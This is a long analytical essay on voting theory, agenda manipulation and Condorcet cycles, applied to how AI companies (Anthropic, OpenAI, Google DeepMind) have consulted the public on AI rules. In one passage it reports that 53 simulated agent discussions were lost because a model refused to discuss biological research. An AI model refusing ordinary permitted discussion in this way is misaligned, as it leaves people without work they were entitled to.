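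Riker also argued that the voters of 1860 had cyclical preferences. Nobody had asked them to rank the four candidates, so he estimated their rankings and found a cycle among the top three. The cycle depends on his assumption that Lincoln's supporters preferred Bell to Douglas, which Mackie thinks is implausible. In the chapter *Antebellum politics concluded* (Mackie, 2003), he finds that Douglas would have beaten each of the others head-to-head and would also have won under four other voting rules. Mackie's rankings are estimates too, but his result does not depend on which of these rules is used.

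If Mackie is right, Lincoln won without a cycle even though a majority preferred Douglas. Riker's broader point is that a losing side can win by splitting its opponents. Lincoln's victory supports that point only if a united Democratic party would have taken votes from Lincoln himself. His support was concentrated in the populous North, so he would have won the electoral college even if every vote for the other three candidates had gone to a single opponent. Mackie blames the result on the presidential election system, which he says was designed to frustrate majorities.

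### Riker's case against the will of the people

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker drew the general conclusion that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty" (quoted in Ingham 2013, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*). By "populism" he meant the belief that voting reveals what the people want and that governments should therefore do it.

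The first of the argument's two steps relies on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He required that a method work for any set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options based only on how people rank those two. He proved that the only methods that meet these requirements make one person a dictator. Every democratic method therefore gives up at least one reasonable requirement, and different methods can pick different winners from the same votes. Riker inferred that the winner depends as much on the method as on the voters.

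The second step in Riker's argument is that even if everyone agreed on a voting method, its results would still be meaningless, because an observer could never tell which ones had been manipulated.

*Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding, 2006) illustrates both steps with an example adapted from Mackie. Five people from a business school and four teetotal theologians must choose one drink for a reception. They use the Borda count, in which each person ranks the drinks and a drink gets one point for every drink ranked below it. When the list has beer and five soft drinks, including coffee, beer beats coffee by five votes to four in a direct vote. But coffee wins the Borda count by 40 points to 25, because the theologians put beer last. Mackie considers this a strength of the method because it reflects how much the theologians object.

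Dowding then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business school ranks these just below beer, and the theologians rank them below everything else. Beer now wins by 61 points to 56, although nobody has changed their opinion of beer or coffee. An organiser who wants an alcoholic drink to win can get that result just by adding more alcoholic drinks to the list. If the theologians notice, they can insincerely rank beer last, and coffee then wins by 56 to 45.

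The same trick could work in a consultation that asked people to rank hundreds of possible rules for an AI. An organiser could protect a favoured rule by adding several stricter versions that its opponents would dislike even more.

Riker still supported democracy, but on the narrower ground that elections let voters remove bad officials. *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, a 2009 online chapter of Mackie's book, replies that if results are meaningless, elections only remove officials at random. Dowding answers that Riker did not mean "random" by "arbitrary". Elections can restrain officials if bad ones are more likely to lose than good ones, even if nobody can say what the people as a whole want. Riker's defence would not help much with a vote that gave an AI a permanent goal, since there would be nobody to vote out afterwards.

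### Mackie's critics

The second step of Riker's argument is the weaker one. We sometimes cannot tell whether a politician has manipulated a vote, but it does not follow that we never can. Caplan, in *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, quotes several of Riker's statements to this effect and finds no charitable way to read them. Mackie adds that a manipulator has to know roughly what voters want. If Depew could find this out in 1902, a historian with letters, speeches and voting records often can too.

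Eight of the 18 chapters in Mackie's book argue that manipulation rarely occurs in real politics. According to Dowding, critics say that Riker and his followers searched almost 3,000 years of history and found only about a dozen examples, and Mackie disputes every one he discusses. *In Riker's Footsteps* (McLean 2009) quotes the legal scholar Don Herzog, who found this so devastating that he "stopped breathing".

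Levmore (2005), however, accused Mackie of caricaturing his opponents in *Public Choice Defended*. When social choice theorists call majority rule incoherent, Levmore says, they usually mean that several outcomes could each win a majority. They do not mean that democracy is no better than dictatorship, since a dictator is likely to impose rules that no majority would support.

Dowding largely accepts Mackie's history, which he calls the finest part of the book, but defends the theory. He also notes that Mackie left out a well-documented case of successful manipulation, in which Plott and Levine designed the agenda for their flying club's choice of aircraft. Mackie excluded the case because he found it distasteful, which is a poor reason to exclude evidence. Plott and Levine knew much more than the other members about how the agenda would affect the vote, and Dowding thinks this difference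 in knowledge makes manipulation possible.

That suggests why manipulation might be rare in the US Senate but still a danger elsewhere. Senators are professionals who watch each other for tricks. Members of the public answering a consultation lack the time and experience to do the same, and the organiser may know far more about their opinions than they know about one another's.

### How often do majorities cycle?

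Researchers can now test part of the dispute directly, because many elections ask voters to rank the candidates. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined the ballots from almost 2,000 such elections. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after national elections in 59 countries. They took 424,413 respondents' ratings of parties or candidates on an 11-point scale and converted them into rankings.

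| Source of rankings | Number of votes | Votes without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked ballots, United States | 538 | 2 |
| Ranked ballots, Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 |
| Ranked ballots, Australian states and mayors | 328 | 0 |
| Surveys after national elections | 253 | 1 |
| Small online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 |

In the ballots from public and professional elections, fewer than one contest in a hundred lacked a Condorcet winner. The only cycle for first place in the national surveys was in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also checked for cycles below first place and found five among 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates.

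Barbaro and Kurella attribute the rarity of cycles to ideology. If most people think of politics as running from left to right, few of them will rank the party in the middle last, and cycles occur only when many people do. The Dutch election of 2017 was extremely close. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat GreenLeft by 376 to 368. A cycle was still unlikely, because the change needed to produce one would have had to come mainly from people who ranked GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66 last, and only about 50 respondents did. When Barbaro and Kurella drew thousands of new samples from the answers in each survey, cycles almost never appeared.

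By contrast, more than a quarter of the online polls had no Condorcet winner. Some of these were probably ties, which are common in small groups. The polls that did have a winner averaged nine options and only 33 voters. How often there is a winner also depends heavily on the subject. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which covers another varied collection of rankings, including sports results as well as votes, reports that 86 per cent of its rankings had an option that beat all others, but only 37 per cent of its rankings of cities did. Even counting options that no other option beats, about a third of the city rankings had no winner.

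Real cycles can be very close. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election, Robin Wonsley Worlobah would have beaten Yusra Arab head-to-head by 15 votes, Arab would have beaten Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon would have beaten Worlobah by 73. The city's counting rule gave Worlobah the seat. Todd and Volić show that three well-known rules for resolving cycles would also have chosen Worlobah, while their own rule would have chosen Arab.

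These counts are strong evidence against Riker's belief that elections usually have no stable winner. They are much weaker evidence about votes on policies, for four reasons.

Parties and candidates reach the ballot only after a long selection. Dowding notes that a shorter list of options always makes cycles less likely, and that the voters' real favourite may not be on it. A low rate of cycles among the options on the ballot doesn't show that the selection was fair.

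Second, policies often divide up benefits, and such choices normally have no Condorcet winner. Körösényi gives income tax proposals as a practical example. Rules about who may use an AI and who shares its income would be at least as prone to cycles.

Third, an ordinary parliamentary vote can hide a cycle. Nurmi notes that with n options, the usual procedure compares only n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. With ten options, that means nine votes for 45 pairs. If an option that lost early would have beaten the final winner, the record doesn't show it, because the two were never compared.

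Fourth, a losing side can win even when majority preferences do not form a cycle. A killer amendment or an ordinary voting rule can defeat a Condorcet winner, the option that would beat every other head-to-head. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, the Condorcet winner became president in 78 per cent of presidential elections. In Mexico in 2000, Vicente Fox won even though, according to the survey, each of the other candidates would have beaten him head-to-head. In Alaska's 2022 special election for Congress, Nick Begich would have beaten either rival head-to-head, but was eliminated first because he had the fewest first preferences.

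So the procedure often decides who wins, as Riker said, but usually for a different reason than he gave. In most of these elections, a majority preferred one candidate to each of the others, but that candidate sometimes lost under the rules used.

### Can discussion put people in order?

If cycles are rare because voters think in terms of left and right, votes on a new subject such as the control of a powerful AI could be more vulnerable to cycles, because people have not yet agreed on what the main disagreement is. Some will think first about safety and others about national independence or the price of medical care, so their rankings may not fit on a single scale.

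Discussion might help with this even if it does not make people agree. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this idea with data from Deliberative Polls. In each poll, a random sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing papers, talks in moderated groups, questions experts, and answers the same survey again.

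List and colleagues looked for the largest share of participants whose preferences were single-peaked along a common order of the options. This means that each participant liked an option less the further it was from their favourite in that order, as Black's median voter theorem assumes. A cycle is impossible if everyone's preferences fit the same order in this way, and unlikely if most people's do.

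The share rose after deliberation. It rose more on subjects the public had not already argued about at length, and among people who seemed to have got the most out of the discussion. Participants came closer to agreeing on what they disagreed about, though they did not generally agree more about which policy was best.

That is encouraging for a public vote on AI, where the subject would be unfamiliar and the need for a clear result great. But the people who write the briefing papers can influence which scale participants use to order the options. If the papers place every option between caution and innovation, participants may line up along that scale and produce a Condorcet winner without considering who controls the AI. Papers that arrange the options from national to global control might produce an equally clear majority for something else. Deliberative Polls try to prevent this by having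 people with opposing views review the papers. This is probably a good safeguard against slanted arguments, but it is less reliable if all the reviewers share the same idea of what the issue is.

### Rules that prevent cycles

Shepsle, a former student of Riker's, used his 1979 result about voting on one issue at a time to explain why real legislatures are stable. They divide subjects among committees, give each committee the first say on its own, and forbid amendments that stray from the subject of a bill. An outcome is stable under such rules if no permitted amendment can defeat it, even though many forbidden ones could. Shepsle later called such an outcome a structure-induced equilibrium, because it depends on the institution as well as what the voters want.

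This explains how a parliament can pass a budget without cycling endlessly through the alternatives. The result is still not neutral, as the example of the 100 delegates shows. Their preferences contain a cycle, and any one of three ordinary rules would stop the voting from cycling if the delegates vote sincerely.

| Rule | What happens | Who gets their first choice |
|---|---|---|
| No amendments on how countries vote | The original assembly beats national control, 60 to 40 | Small countries |
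| Amend the motion, then vote on it | The amendment passes, 75 to 25, and national control wins, 65 to 35 | Opponents of any assembly |
| Vote on the motion, then amend it | The motion passes, 60 to 40, and the amendment then passes, 75 to 25 | Populous countries |

Each rule sounds reasonable. The first keeps the debate on the subject, the second makes sure delegates know what they are adopting, and the third settles the principle before the details. A drafter who knew the delegates' preferences could therefore choose the winner while appearing only to tidy up the procedure. Without such a rule, the delegates could keep replacing one decision with another forever, and the result would depend on who managed to stop the process.

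Riker recognized this difficulty in a 1980 article, where he described institutions as "congealed tastes", meaning that a group's rules are the result of earlier choices. People who keep losing under the rules will eventually try to change them, and the instability that Shepsle had removed from the votes will return in arguments about procedure. Changing the rules usually takes much longer than changing a policy because it is harder to do. The delay gives a society some stability, and it gives whoever wrote the rules an influence that can continue after they are gone.

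Riker's own remedy has the same drawback. In a passage reproduced in *Quotation of the Day…* (2013), he wrote that the main defence against populist excesses was to keep the constitutional limits inherited from the eighteenth century. Those limits make it harder for a temporary majority to abuse its power, which would be valuable if the majority could give orders to a very powerful AI. But they also protect whatever arrangements the drafters preferred. The drafters of the US Constitution had state legislatures choose senators, and required two-thirds of each house of Congress to propose an amendment. In February 1911, an amendment to let voters elect senators directly failed in the Senate because 54 votes to 33 fell short of two-thirds.

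## Who set the questions when AI companies asked the public?

AI companies have begun to ask members of the public how their systems should behave. About a thousand people usually take part, and the companies have kept the final decision for themselves. But the organisers have described their methods in unusual detail, so outsiders can examine each step and identify the choices that the public did not make.

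### Anthropic's 21 examples

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles for them to follow. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to produce a constitution from the suggestions of ordinary Americans. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Collective Constitutional AI* and acknowledge that it involved many judgement calls.

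The organisers chose the topic, which was how the chatbot should behave. Under the heading "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!", participants could say how it should answer people, but not whether Anthropic should build it, who should own it or when it was safe to release. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left out decisions about how an AI company is run, and that their work might distract people from those decisions.

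The organisers also chose who could answer. A survey firm recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but accepted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Pilot runs without this filter had drawn many junk responses. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had already heard of or used ChatGPT. I think they assumed this too readily, since a person can hear of a product without being interested enough to read about it and discuss it.

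Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers wrote 21 "seed" statements so that the first visitors had something to vote on. Seven drew on Anthropic's existing constitution, including one that the AI should not be threatening or aggressive. The other 14 covered topics ranging from helpfulness to protecting free speech even when the content is offensive. Participants read on the page that the rules came from "people like you", which was not true of the seeds.

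Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference. After moderation there were 275 statements to vote on, and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the seeds. The finished constitution partly supports this view. Nine of the 21 seeds were included, some merged with similar statements. Slightly under half of all statements scored high enough to be included, so the seeds had no obvious advantage.

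Five of the seven company-inspired seeds survived, compared with four of the other 14, probably because hardly anyone objects to a rule against endorsing torture. The moderators also deleted duplicates, so if a participant independently proposed the same rule as a seed, only one version would have remained.

The seeds may have had more influence on what other people proposed. The organisers had changed Polis so that participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. The first people to propose a rule had therefore already voted on all 21 seeds, and later participants read their proposals. The organisers intended some of this influence. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed rules that were out of scope, so the organisers used the seeds to show them what a suitable rule looked like. To measure the seeds'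 effect, they would have had to run the whole exercise again with different ones.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, which the moderators cut to 275 using criteria they had set in advance. Most of the cuts were probably uncontroversial, since they covered duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements too garbled to understand. But the moderators also removed statements they considered irrelevant, including "The AI should report illegal activity". They reasoned, correctly, that a list of principles could not give the chatbot any means of reporting a crime. This let the training method determine which answers counted, even though whether an AI should inform on its users is an important question and the public might have wanted Anthropic to build a means of reporting or promise never to build one.

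### How Anthropic's organisers counted the votes

Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. To select statements, the organisers scored each one by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.72. Huang and colleagues chose this measure over simple popularity to protect the smaller group from the larger one.

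Huang and colleagues still had to choose a minimum score. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then took the public's statements, highest score first, until they had 95 ideas there too. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so the statement in the example would have just missed it even though more than four-fifths of participants supported it. They admit that no threshold was the "true" one. They wanted a list of similar length because they thought it made the training more likely to work, and because it would make the two constitutions easier to compare.

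Two people independently split the statements into separate ideas, three people independently merged similar ideas, and each team settled its differences by consensus. The organisers then reworded the merged ideas as instructions. For example, they changed "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final constitution had 75 principles.

This way of counting favours rules that hardly anyone opposes. None of the eight seeds that the organisers had labelled potentially controversial made it into the public constitution, although a participant's milder rule about conspiracy theories did. One of the eight put the common good above individual preferences, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Without either, the constitution does not rank one above the other. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles,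 so where the public disagreed, the model in effect did whatever the rest of its training had taught it to do.

The public's input did change both the constitution and the model's behavior. Huang and colleagues found that only about half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, and that the public one put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about as well on language and mathematics.

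But it was a research model, and nothing obliged Anthropic to use the public's principles in its products. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company later used one of the clauses to train a model it released.

### OpenAI's four answers

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec with its rules for how its models should behave. In pilot studies, OpenAI had around 1,000 people review its models' behaviour and some proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) described a later, fuller exercise with about the same number of people, who lived in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

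Participants saw between five and 20 prompts and did not read the Model Spec itself. OpenAI had selected the prompts because people might reasonably disagree about the right response. Each prompt came with four answers, three that OpenAI had generated to represent different realistic opinions and one from its model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the answers, explained their choices and scored criteria that OpenAI had written. They could also write their own criteria, which gave them some chance to say that all four answers had missed what mattered.

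OpenAI then had another AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time, and OpenAI concluded that the public largely agreed with its rules.

That figure depends heavily on which answers people could choose from. Suppose a researcher offers two sensible answers and two plainly bad ones, then counts how often a person and the model rank a pair the same way. Four of the six possible pairs set a sensible answer against a bad one, and everybody will agree on those. If people are evenly split on the other two pairs, agreement still averages five out of six, or 83 per cent. The agreement rate could therefore be higher than OpenAI's even if the public were evenly divided over which sensible answer is better, which is the question that matters most.

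OpenAI's answers were probably closer in quality than this, because the company had tried to make three of them represent real differences of opinion. Agreement of 80 per cent would then mean more, but it would still not show whether people would have preferred a fifth answer. Similarly, in Australia's referendum, the votes for and against the republic on the ballot did not reveal that most people ranked a different republic first.

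The 80 per cent also measures agreement with a model's reading of the rules. The rules are vague in places, and OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might apply them differently. It adds that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model's interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

The agreement rate is more useful for finding disagreement. Participants and the model differed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI could not have produced these differences just by including obviously bad answers, since those would have raised agreement. It has published the data, so outsiders can check which comparisons were easy.

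OpenAI tried two methods of inferring from the rankings what rules participants wanted. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes to the Model Spec, and in the other an AI model did so. Staff then revised the proposals and reviewed them internally, weighing people's preferences against safety policy, practical limits and product changes already under way. OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not show participants the final proposals to check whether it had understood their views correctly.

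The Model Spec arranges instructions in a hierarchy, and OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in that hierarchy. The public therefore had least influence over the rules that users and developers cannot override. If the reviewers rejected a proposal, the existing rule stayed, so the company controlled both the final decision and the default.

OpenAI had some good reasons for this. Participants judged each case separately and did not have to weigh principles against each other. A person might want a chatbot to write a persuasive political message for one user without considering that someone could order a million of them. OpenAI's reviewers were supposed to consider such risks. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* describes mixed arrangements of this kind, in which the public supplies judgements and experts may veto some of them or add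 considerations. But in OpenAI's case the experts worked for the company whose rules were under review.

OpenAI seems not to have published another round since, though it may have run one. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI wrote that it was investing in public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment to help keep humanity in control of AI. In October, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains, the company reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

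Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's description, the company writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The description gives no role to people who are affected by the model but neither build with it nor use it.

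### Google DeepMind's four priorities

Most people will never have time to discuss dozens of AI policies, so researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether AI agents could do it for them. Each agent interviewed one person and then represented them in a group of agents, while another AI wrote up the group's policy. Anthis, Burke and colleagues published the results in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (November 2026).

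At first, the groups could write whatever they liked. In 1,000 discussions, agents representing simulated people wrote rules for "swarms", large numbers of AI agents working together. Each discussion ended as early as possible because everybody already agreed. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90 per cent of the time and in another group's policy 69 per cent of the time, which suggests that many groups wrote much the same thing. More than nine in ten policies required humans to approve some kinds of action.

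Anthis and colleagues changed the question to study real disagreement. Instead of writing rules, each group divided a fixed budget among four priorities that the researchers had set. The outcomes varied more, and there was more potential for dissatisfaction.

This makes the agreement in Anthropic's exercise harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation, and suggested that public participation in AI might transcend partisan divides. But most of their participants' statements could be supported without making a trade-off. A person can agree that an AI should be kind, honest and creative without saying how much honesty to give up for kindness. Google's groups were simulated, so they are weak evidence about real people, but they show that an organiser can get agreement or disagreement by changing the form of the question.

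The choice of priorities mattered too. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos and audio made with AI), the groups could spend the budget on:

- better tools for detecting them
- teaching people to spot them
- punishing people who post them
- letting people have AI content that resembles them removed from websites

None of these would restrict the AI tools that make deepfakes. The group had to allocate the whole budget, so a person who wanted such restrictions could only choose which of the other options to support. Google makes such tools, though nothing suggests that the researchers left out restrictions for that reason.

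A concern can also receive more money because it is listed as several priorities. Under "AI and Privacy", one priority limited government surveillance, while the other three concerned the personal data that AI systems use: consent, using as little as possible, and ownership. A group that split the money evenly would spend three-quarters of it on data. If the researchers had listed data as one priority and surveillance as three, the same even split would have put three-quarters toward limiting surveillance.

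The wording was not neutral either. Under "AI and the Economy", the description of growth mentioned productivity, jobs and business opportunities, while the description of job protection said that laws would keep work for humans even if AI did it better. Anthis and colleagues explain that they worded the priorities partly so that the simulated people would divide their budgets fairly evenly among them. That is sensible for an experiment about bargaining, but it means the resulting budgets don't measure what the public wants.

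### Who gets their way in a discussion among agents

With the questions fixed, Anthis and colleagues measured what gave an agent influence. They started 6,000 discussions among agents representing simulated people and kept 5,947. They lost the other 53 because a model refused to discuss biological research. They compared the budget each person wanted with the one the group adopted. Suppose someone wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the group chose 25 per cent for each. The differences add up to 40 points, and half of that is 20, so the two budgets are 80 per cent the same.

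People got closer to the budget they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences as numbers. Exaggerating the numbers also helped, but less than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence, while those that ran on Mistral Large had less than the rest. Using logical arguments rather than personal stories made no significant difference.

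A separate run of 6,000 discussions, using only Google's Gemini models, gives an idea of the size of these effects.

| Difference between agents | Gain in similarity to the person's own budget, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Taking part in the group, compared with not being in it | 6.2 |
| Stating preferences as numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Ten more words in each message | 0.4 |
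| One step less cooperative on a ten-step scale | 0.3 |

These effects are large compared with the benefit of having an agent in the group at all. If the effect of length is constant, an agent that writes 100 words at a time gains about 3.4 points over one that writes five, more than half that benefit. Participants could learn some of these tricks and cancel out one another's advantage, but the organiser decides who speaks last and may choose which model represents whom, so participants could not easily correct an unfair arrangement.

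The researchers then tried the system on 746 Americans. Each person took part in three processes, in random order and on randomly chosen topics. In one, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent spoke for the person. In the last, a single AI interviewed the person and wrote the policy without discussion. On a scale of one to ten, people gave the direct discussion an average of 7.6, representation by an agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. They rated the first two processes about equally fair.

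Many participants felt that their agent had represented them accurately, though one complained that theirs was "steamrolled". About 80 per cent were moderately or extremely worried that somebody could manipulate such a system.

All three processes used the same four priorities for a given topic, so these ratings show which way of answering people preferred, not whether they thought the question was fair. The study also did not include a group made up only of humans. When asked to imagine one, participants split evenly on whether they would prefer it to being represented by an agent.

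Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could also discuss matters involving information that companies and governments cannot readily share with the public. This could bring outside views into decisions that insiders now make alone. But people could not check what the organiser had told their agents, or tell whether an important option or fact was missing.

### From advice to control

Ovadya and colleagues rate such exercises on a scale called the Democracy Levels, which runs from L0 to L5 and measures how much power an organisation has handed over to a democratic process. They use "remit" to mean the instruction that defines what the process must decide and, sometimes, what form the answer must take.

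| Level | What the public process can do | Who starts it and sets the remit |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the company decides alone | No process is needed |
| L1 | Give advice, which the company interprets as it likes | The company, whenever it wants |
| L2 | Make a decision that takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand | The company |
| L3 | Make a binding decision within the remit | The company |
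| L4 | Make binding decisions regularly | An agreed event starts the process, on a subject fixed in advance |
| L5 | Decide when and how to hold such processes | Democratic bodies that check one another |

Ovadya and colleagues say outright that the company chooses the remit at L1. Their definitions of L2 and L3 give the public more power over the answer but do not take away the company's choice of question, so the table gives the company that role at those levels too. A company could therefore reach L3 by promising to obey a vote between two options it had written itself. Dahl's property owners, who let everyone vote but kept control of the agenda, could have run an association at L3. Only L5 seems to meet Dahl's condition that the members have final control of the agenda.

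Ovadya and colleagues describe Anthropic's exercise as arguably a move from L0 to L1. It could have reached L2 if the company had committed in advance to a procedure for merging, rewording and accepting or rejecting the public's principles. OpenAI's 2025 exercise took place after they wrote, but it closely fits their description of L1, since OpenAI chose the prompts and its staff decided what to do with the results. Google's experiment has no level of its own because it tested a method and did not decide a policy. A company could use the same agents to collect advice or to make binding decisions.

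A high level does not by itself make a process democratic. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for its rulings on individual posts, because Meta has to follow them. But the board was not designed to represent the public, and its opinions on Meta's general policies are only advisory, which puts them at L1. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they are also at L1.

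Ovadya and colleagues do not want companies to move up the scale too quickly. If participants are badly informed or easy to manipulate, a binding vote commits everyone to a bad decision. They suggest judging a company by whether it improves on current practice, and using the levels to expose companies that claim to be more democratic than they are. This seems reasonable for a first experiment, but a company that still chose every question could look much more democratic at L3.

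### Asking people for problems

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help govern AI. Moats and Ganguly, in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program*, studied the results and interviewed or corresponded with about half the teams. In its call for proposals, OpenAI had asked for methods that could work online with at least 500 people and had sketched a hypothetical system based on Polis. Most teams then built variations on Polis. OpenAI had influenced their designs by describing what it would fund, though it did not steer the teams once they had the money.

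Moats and Ganguly found six assumptions behind the programme. Participation had to scale up, concern a single general model and take one standard form. The participants had to be a representative sample and agree on abstract principles. Some teams challenged one or another of these assumptions. A group in Michigan, for example, worked with African artists on an image generator that would credit and pay them for the use of their work.

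Moats and Ganguly's most important complaint is that nearly all the teams asked people for solutions, in the form of rules for an AI, rather than asking about their problems. One team told them that OpenAI preferred this. Somebody who thinks the trouble lies in a company's business model, or who does not want AI in their school at all, has no rule to suggest. Moats and Ganguly compare this with public hearings on nuclear power in Britain in the 1970s. Activists wanted to argue that nuclear power made no economic sense, but the hearings sidelined them by requiring other kinds of evidence.

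To see what a more open question would produce, Moats and Ganguly had teachers in Kolkata, India, use ChatGPT to write quizzes and then asked them what problems it might cause. The researchers had expected complaints that its examples were too Western. The teachers were not much bothered by that, but one worried that if teachers across the country all used ChatGPT, students would learn to predict the questions. The researchers had found this small, informal group through personal contacts and prompted it several times about cultural bias. Still, the teacher raised an issue the researchers had not thought of, which participants could hardly have done by ranking four supplied answers.

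OpenAI's 2025 exercise addressed part of this criticism, because people judged particular cases instead of abstract principles. One of the ten teams had proposed this approach in 2023, and Moats and Ganguly believe that OpenAI later involved some of that team's members. But OpenAI selected the prompts for these cases.

The critics also object that the results did not bind OpenAI. They quote Marci Harris of POPVOX, who said that without something at stake such exercises are just "market research". OpenAI had said from the start that the programme was a non-binding experiment, and that online methods would lose some of the benefits of meeting in person. Moats and Ganguly accept that a pilot cannot do everything, but they worry that it sets a precedent for what people expect later. They would like governments and communities to organise some of this work, instead of leaving it to AI companies.

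The organisers' reasons for asking narrow questions are mostly practical. Anthropic's researchers needed statements their training method could use, and had seen participants struggle without examples. OpenAI wanted views on detailed behaviour from people who had no time to read a long rulebook. Google's researchers needed a question on which people would disagree. Each reason is good enough for an experiment, and little suggests that any organiser was trying to rig the result.

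They become less convincing if a company treats the result as public approval of its rules. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* explains why companies might want such approval. Nobody can prove which values are correct, so people may object that an AI imposes somebody else's values on them, and giving everyone affected a say is one way to answer that objection. But this works only for the matters on which people had a say. A person who ranked four answers about a conspiracy theory did not agree to the choice of those four, or to a rule that the company wrote afterwards and never showed them.

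## What changes when an AI drafts the options?

A human drafter can write only a few versions of a question and has to guess how people will respond, while a language model can write dozens in seconds and predict how each voter would rank them. Researchers have built systems that do this, and participants often like the results, although they see very few of the versions the system generated.

### The Habermas Machine

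Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes statements that a divided group can endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

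Each member of a group first writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts several possible group statements, and a second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winner or the top few. The members rank what they see and criticise the winner in writing. The system then uses their criticisms to write and select revised statements in the same way.

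Groups preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the machine has not yet been shown to beat professionals. Its effect on agreement is more impressive. Tessler and colleagues found that the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points after people used the machine. The gap did not grow in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

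The voting rule inside the machine prevents one kind of manipulation, because adding near copies of a statement neither splits its vote nor helps it. Under the Borda count at the business school's reception, by contrast, adding alcoholic drinks helped beer win. But no voting rule can pick a statement that the first model never wrote. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the original system did nothing to make the drafts diverse except check that the model did not write exactly the same one twice.

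If the machine writes 32 drafts, it has to discard most of them because people have limited time, so it shows them only the four it predicts they will like best. But its predictions can be wrong, and Tessler and colleagues warn that they may be less accurate for people who struggle to express their views or do not write in standard English. The machine could then discard a draft those people would have liked without their knowing it existed.

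The machine's drafts also determine how much weight each side gets. On average, 29 per cent of a divided group held the minority opinion, and the first statements gave that opinion 29 per cent of the weight. After the criticisms, its weight rose to 36 per cent. No group voted on how much influence its minority should have, though many people would welcome the increase.

In 2023 the researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The researchers checked whether groups moved towards the side the machine's statements favoured, and found no statistically significant link. The estimate was positive but imprecise, so a moderate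 effect is still possible. The check covered only whether statements leaned towards yes or no, so it would not have detected a machine consistently leaving out an awkward issue.

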